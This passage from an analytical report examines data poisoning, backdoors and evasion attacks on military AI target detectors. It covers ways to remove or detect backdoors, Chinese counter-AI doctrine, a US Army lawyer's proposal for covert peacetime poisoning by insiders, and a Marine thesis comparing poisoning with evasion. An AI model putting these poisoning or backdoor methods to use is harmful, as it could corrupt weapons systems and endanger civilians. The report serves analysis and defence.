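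According to the study, a few rounds of clean training can make backdoors ineffective. But in the later T-shirt and traffic-sign experiments on detectors, backdoors often survived further training on clean images, although global misclassification mostly faded. The type of backdoor, the model and the amount of clean data all seem to affect whether a backdoor survives, and the defender usually doesn't know the type.

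Retraining is still worth doing, since armies have to adapt a pretrained model to their own images anyway, but it is hard to know whether it has removed a backdoor. Truong and colleagues could measure the attack success rate before and after retraining because they had chosen the trigger. An army that doesn't know the trigger can't do this and would have to rely on scanners for finished models, which miss some backdoors.

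A safer course is to train a second detector from scratch on trusted images alone, run both detectors on recent footage, and have a person check the frames where they disagree. The second detector will be worse overall because it lacks the pretraining, so most disagreements will be its mistakes. But if the main detector keeps missing trucks with the same mark on the roof and the weaker one finds them, engineers have good reason to suspect the pretrained model.

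Both methods rely on the trusted images having correct labels. If a dishonest annotator has worked on them, retraining could put a new fault into the detector.

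## What Chinese and Western military writers propose and claim

Military writers in China and the West increasingly treat an enemy's AI as something to deceive, and some describe data poisoning as a practical weapon. They often discuss decoys, camouflage and corrupted training data together, although the evidence for each differs greatly.

### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, stages mock battles between a Red and a Blue force at Zhurihe, a desert training ground. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night exercise there in which Blue fired on what looked like Red's artillery and saw plumes rise from the batteries. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, exercise control called a halt and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units.

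Red's commander said afterwards that the range was full of decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. According to the commander, these misled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and Blue revealed its own positions by firing at them. The Russian officer Irgiz gave a similar account of the mannequins at Kostiantynivka.

The exercise is decent evidence that decoys can beat a force that uses AI, but it does not show that the AI was the weak point. Blue presumably had human commanders too, and people fell for dummy guns long before there were detectors. Testing whether the AI was at fault would require repeating the battle with human analysts choosing targets from the same sensor data. Defense One gives no count of real and fake guns, and in an exercise the umpires' rules determine which guns count as destroyed. The account also describes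 no change to the training of Blue's software. The decoys worked while the software was in use, so this was evasion rather than data poisoning.

An exercise could still produce good training data, because Red knows which guns were fake. Annotators of footage from Ukraine seldom know this. If the PLA keeps its sensor recordings and labels the decoys correctly, Blue's next model should be harder to fool, at least with the same decoys.

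### Data, algorithms and computing power

In May 2025 PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, described a scheme for what Chinese writers call counter-AI warfare. According to Defense One, the scheme divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends attacking all three at once. The article was probably Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie's 关注智能化战争中的反人工智能作战 ("Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare"), published on 20 May, which Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) cite in a review of Chinese military writing in *PLA Watch #5*.

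| Proposed measure | Heading in the Chinese scheme | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's radar, heat or visual signature | Data | While the model is in use |
| Corrupted examples slipped into the enemy's data | Data | During training, if they reach a training set |
| Inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak points | Algorithms | While the model is in use |
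| Strikes on data centres and floods of electromagnetic noise | Computing power | While the model is in use |

Only the corrupted examples are data poisoning. The doctrine's heading "data" covers everything a model takes in, during training or while searching for targets. The grouping makes sense for a commander who wants the enemy's system to fail by any means, but it makes the doctrine a poor guide to whether China plans to corrupt anyone's training set.

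A 2024 PLA study cited by Defense One is more explicit, listing data pollution and backdoor insertion among "soft-kill" techniques. In the three-part scheme, "soft kill" instead means overloading the enemy's computers. Chinese writers clearly know about poisoning but have not settled where it belongs in their plans. Defense One's summary includes no method for getting a corrupted picture into an American training set.

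Chinese officers were worried about their own side's vulnerability years earlier. A 2020 PLA Daily article on military AI risks warned that algorithms built on big data are still fragile when exposed to "toxic data" (有毒数据), and that breaking into and damaging an enemy's systems is normal in war. In April 2025 the newspaper warned that officers could become dependent on the technology and amplify biases in its training data. It proposed including deception in simulations so that officers would practise overruling bad advice from a machine.

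China has a strong motive to deceive American detectors. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. China's deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back, and the researchers fear that AI will help the United States find, track and destroy them. China has about 620 warheads in total, while the United States has around 1,800 deployed. Mobile missile launchers are also a rare class, the kind in which a few false images could do the most damage. But China could also protect its launchers by hiding them or building dummies, without tampering with American training data.

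### What Chinese forces practise and companies sell

The known drills concentrate on telling real targets from fake ones. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to an exercise, and its pilots had to distinguish between them. A 2024 Chinese study proposed a way for underwater drones to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. Both the exercise and the study aim to resist deception while the drones are in use.

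Chinese companies also sell much of what a deceiver would need. Defense One names Huaqin Technology, which offers camouflage against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras, and JX Gauss, which sells full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. These products change only what a sensor records, and the companies market them as camouflage and decoys.

The software on sale is mostly defensive. Tencent Cloud, for example, offers tools to block tainted data, and RealAI's RealSafe automatically generates test cases designed to fool a model. Defense One argues that these products also improve the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. This is plausible for evasion, since an attacker would also start by looking for inputs that fool a model. It is less convincing for poisoning, because nobody learns how to get pictures into a foreign training set by testing a finished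 model.

Chinese state media also emphasise decoys. Chinascope, a site that summarises Chinese-language media, reports that a *People's Daily* article of 1 January 2026 on electronic warfare recommended AI-generated decoys among other countermeasures. The newspaper claimed that such warfare was already moving from theory into deployment, but it was referring to electronic warfare in general.

Morris and colleagues give reasons to doubt how much of the doctrine the PLA could carry out. In the same series of articles in May 2025, Chinese officers complained of incompatible hardware and software, data that units could not share, and commanders who relied on intuition. If the PLA struggles to combine its own data, it would probably find it hard to manipulate an enemy's. But an intelligence service might do this instead, and the army's newspaper would not show how capable that service is.

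### A proposal for covert American poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wants the United States to secretly poison its rivals' military AI, starting in peacetime. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he gives the example of enemy drones that learn to recognise military vehicles and, after poisoning, might misidentify American ones. The Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, published the article as his personal opinion.

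Conti's legal argument relies on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US openly acknowledging its role. The president has to approve such an action in a formal finding, and the government has to notify Congress. Conti argues that poisoning qualifies because it secretly weakens a foreign military capability. Conti also reads a Pentagon manual on intelligence activities as allowing defence intelligence units to exploit foreign military technology under proper authority, though the manual doesn't mention poisoning. An intelligence agency would lead the operation with military support, as in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound.

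Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not strictly bind a peacetime operation, but thinks planners should follow its principles anyway. In Conti's view, they should corrupt only military systems, expect a concrete military advantage, and design the fault to appear only in clearly defined military situations, so that it does not lead to civilian deaths.

The last condition is hard to meet because it requires a reliable backdoor, and most experiments that produced one gave the attacker control over labels or the training process. Cruder poisoning can make a detector more dangerous to civilians. In the Dutch test, wrong labels led detectors to misclassify civilian cars as military trucks even without the trigger. Conti recognises that if a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States.

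Title 50 can determine who may order an operation, but Conti concedes that poisoning would not "ensure misidentification" and might only make it statistically more likely.

Conti thinks a compromised engineer on the enemy's side would offer the best chance of success, but would also be the hardest and riskiest route. Agents could also enter a foreign laboratory, a contractor or a store of training data. Conti calls this "not hypothetical", but supports the claim with a statistic from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* that more than 90% of Chinese students who come to the United States for a doctorate in AI stay after graduating. Their presence might help American agencies find recruits, but it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a Chinese model, and graduates who stay in America are not working in Chinese military laboratories.

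An agency with such an insider might prefer to steal a copy of the detector. American engineers could then test paint schemes on the copy until one worked, which Russian crews apparently cannot do with the Hornet. The theft would leave no altered pictures for the enemy to find, but the disguise could stop working once the detector was retrained.

Conti also warns that rivals could do the same to the United States, which relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data. Revealing an American poisoning programme could encourage them, but a rival that already wants to poison American data would probably try anyway.

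### "No longer a hypothetical vulnerability"

Hershkovitz presents poisoning as a practical method and "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". This is right for AI in general, since users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. The memorandum's three other main cases are the Pravda network and two research studies. The web-scale work on Wikipedia and LAION altered no public data, and a 2018 study of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, found that small changes to biomedical data misled a clinical model. Neither study shows an enemy poisoning a system in use, and none of the four cases involves a military detector.

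The Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation that has published propaganda on a huge scale, is the best evidence that a state-linked group can get material into training data. In the summary, Hershkovitz warns only that AI developers may later collect its text. Mark Ginsberg's July 2026 Breaking Defense commentary, *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, reports that they already have. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. One major model with public weights repeated material of this kind almost word for word.

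The same method would be much less effective against a detector. A language model learns to predict the text it is trained on, so a group that publishes millions of pages directly supplies what the model learns. A propaganda network could flood the web with pictures of tanks, but it would still have to get false labels past an army's annotators or corrupt a pretrained model.

Ginsberg writes that adversaries are poisoning the models defence analysts rely on, but also that it is "unclear" whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. The second statement fits the evidence better. Ginsberg also overstates how permanent the damage is by calling full retraining the only fix. Further training on clean images nearly removed one of the backdoors Truong and colleagues tested, though it worked less well on others.

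The commentary also suggests that governments can shape what models learn by keeping information out of public view, a possibility that matters more for detectors. Ginsberg notes that several satellite companies have limited what they publish under American pressure. A country that hides a new launcher isn't poisoning data, but it makes images of the launcher rare in everyone else's training sets, and therefore easier to corrupt.

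In *The Data Is the Target*, an article in the legal and security publication Lawfare, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data "opens the door" to data corruption as a military strategy. They point to the American use of Maven for targeting decisions in the Iran war, similar decision-support systems in Russia, China and Israel, and reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

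The spread of these systems supports that claim about opportunity. The Iranian example also suggests that countries relying on commercial models might be the most exposed, because they can't check what data the models were trained on. An army that labels its own drone footage can at least inspect the images.

### Turtles, rifles and grey hulls

Some writers cite evasion attacks as proof that data poisoning is real. In January 2022, *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, published an article that called data poisoning "not theoretical". Its real-world examples were a Google algorithm that mistook turtles for rifles and a Tesla that a Chinese firm had steered into oncoming traffic. In both cases, researchers changed the input to a finished model, by altering the turtle's surface in one and the road markings in the other, and did not touch the training data.

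NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), lists evasion and data poisoning as separate terms. A developer who confused the two and treated the turtle as a poisoning case would search the training set for bad pictures and find none, and the model would remain just as easy to fool.

The *Proceedings* article includes one real example of poisoning, a study at Texas A&M University. As the article describes it, the attacker adds a faint pattern to some training pictures of stop signs. The model learns to associate the pattern with stopping, so a car brakes at a speed-limit sign with the same pattern. The researchers reported success rates of up to 100%. The article acknowledges that they were studying a possible crash, not one that had happened.

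The article's advice is better than its examples, though armies at war will find some of it hard to follow. It recommends that projects not share datasets, because one infected collection would compromise every system trained on it. Ukraine shares its combat data with many developers and foreign partners, presumably because separate collections would be much smaller and slower to build. The article also recommends hiding from the enemy how an army collects its data. That could protect a web collection or a labelling contractor, but Russian crews already know that Ukrainian drones are filming them.

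A second *Proceedings* article, which the U.S. Naval Institute published in May 2022, is explicitly about deceiving trained models. It warns that adversaries are already training ship-recognition systems on pictures of American ships at sea and in port. Such a system might learn that destroyers have grey hulls and that container ships are black, blue or green, so it might mistake a repainted destroyer for a container ship. The article also suggests using removable structures to change a ship's outline.

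The article urges the navy to begin now. But if the navy sails disguised destroyers through foreign ports in peacetime, the other side will photograph them, label the images correctly and train its detectors on them. The article does not address this problem. A disguise meant for evasion works best if the navy keeps it hidden until war begins.

To poison the training data, the navy would instead have to display a removable feature on every destroyer for years and then take it off. As with the striped Russian trucks, the gain would probably be small, because older pictures would show the destroyers without the feature. A new class of ship would be an exception, since no older pictures of it would exist.

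China may also be able to make training pictures that the US Navy cannot influence. The article mentions satellite images of full-scale mock-ups of American warships on missile ranges in western China, and suggests that China may use the mock-ups to test target-recognition algorithms. China could also photograph them, painted the way it expects the real ships to be painted. The photographs would be poor substitutes for pictures of real ships at sea, but they would be correctly labelled.

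### The argument from secrecy

The lack of a public case is easy to explain, since both sides would keep one secret. The attacker would want to continue using the fault, and the victim would not want to admit that its weapons were unreliable. Hershkovitz adds that an attacker can plant a fault that stays dormant until a crisis, leaving the defender unsure whether a model is clean. Until the fault was triggered, there would be no failed strike to investigate.

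A calculation shows how much this argument can support. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30% chance that an army has already poisoned an enemy's detector, and that such an attack would have a 10% chance of becoming public. If no case has become public, the estimate should fall to:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28

The estimate depends heavily on how well armies keep attacks secret. The lack of public cases hardly lowers it if almost all attacks stay hidden, but would lower it to about 8% if four in five became public. No level of secrecy raises it above 30%. Secrecy can explain why there are no public cases, but it isn't evidence that hidden ones exist, so anyone who thinks poisoning is common needs other evidence.

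A victim that discovered poisoning might also be unable to keep it secret. If Ukraine found poisoned frames in its collection, it would have to warn the companies and foreign partners that had trained on them, and each warning would raise the chance of a leak. Armies in this war have also been keen to publicise enemy tricks that failed, as Ukraine's 42nd Brigade did with the dummy launcher. An attack that nobody noticed would be much more likely to stay secret.

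Dormant faults can leave a record. If an attacker edited files or labels, the altered ones may still be in storage, though scenes staged for the enemy's cameras would leave no altered files. Scanners can also find some strong backdoors before the trigger appears.

### A Marine Corps comparison of evasion and poisoning

In his master's thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), Major Brian Strom of the US Marine Corps tries to measure which kind of deception requires the bigger change. Troops normally fire at an enemy position to make the soldiers in it keep their heads down while others advance, but an autonomous weapon feels no fear, so Strom proposes deception as a substitute.

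In Strom's threat model, a defender collects correctly labelled pictures of military vehicles from the web, trains a classifier on them and sends it to the battlefield. The attacker can either place altered pictures where the defender will collect them or change the camouflage of real vehicles. Strom assumes the attacker knows the training set and the algorithm.

Strom's experiment used random points on a flat graph instead of pictures. The points formed two clusters, which stood for two classes of object, and Strom trained a classifier to separate them with a straight line. For evasion, Strom moved one target point until it crossed the line. Poisoning meant keeping the target fixed and moving a single training point until retraining shifted the line past the target. Over 10,000 trials, the poisoning move was on average 164.9 times as long as the evasion move.

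A simplified version with single numbers shows where such a large ratio comes from. Suppose the training set has 100 trucks with an average value of 0 and 100 cars with an average of 10. The classifier draws its boundary halfway, at 5. A truck with a value of 4 has to change by only 1 to reach the boundary. To bring the boundary down to 4 instead, the attacker has to lower one class's average by 2, and doing that by altering a single picture out of 100 means changing the picture by 200. With *n* pictures in each class:

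poisoning change / evasion change = 2*n*

The ratio depends on the size of the training set, not on the distance between classes. Strom likewise found no link between the ratio and the distance between clusters. Strom's classifier also takes the spread of the points into account, so the formula is only a rough guide to the thesis result. It does show that 164.9 is not a general ratio between the two attacks. In the simplified example, an attacker who alters ten pictures has to change each by only 20. A backdoor also does not work by moving the boundary across the whole class.

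The poisoning was also easy for an owner to notice in any ordinary test, because it cut the classifiers' accuracy to 77.5% of its original level on average. A classifier that had been right 95% of the time would fall to about 74%.

Strom's measure does not account for the advantage that one poisoning attack can help many vehicles. Once the boundary has moved to 4, every truck with a value of 4 or more passes as a car, whereas evasion requires repainting each truck. If every truck needed the same change, poisoning would require less total change than evasion for an army with more than about 165 trucks. The measure also treats all changes as equally difficult, although editing a picture is much easier than altering the outline of a tank.

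The results are weak evidence about modern detectors, which learn from thousands of pixels and do not separate classes with a straight line. Strom also tried a second type of simple classifier, but the attacks on it worked too erratically for a useful comparison. Strom recommends further research into both attacks and into combining them.

Its finding about the attacker's knowledge probably matters more for armies than the ratio does. An attacker who knew only the general distribution of the training data was at a considerable disadvantage compared with one who had the data. Strom considers full knowledge a reasonable assumption because many companies publish their methods. The May 2022 *Proceedings* article assumes instead that deceivers will have to practise on their best guess at the enemy's model. Russia's experience with the captured Hornet supports the article's assumption, and an army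 that cannot extract a detector from a drone in its own workshop is even less likely to know which pictures the detector was trained on.
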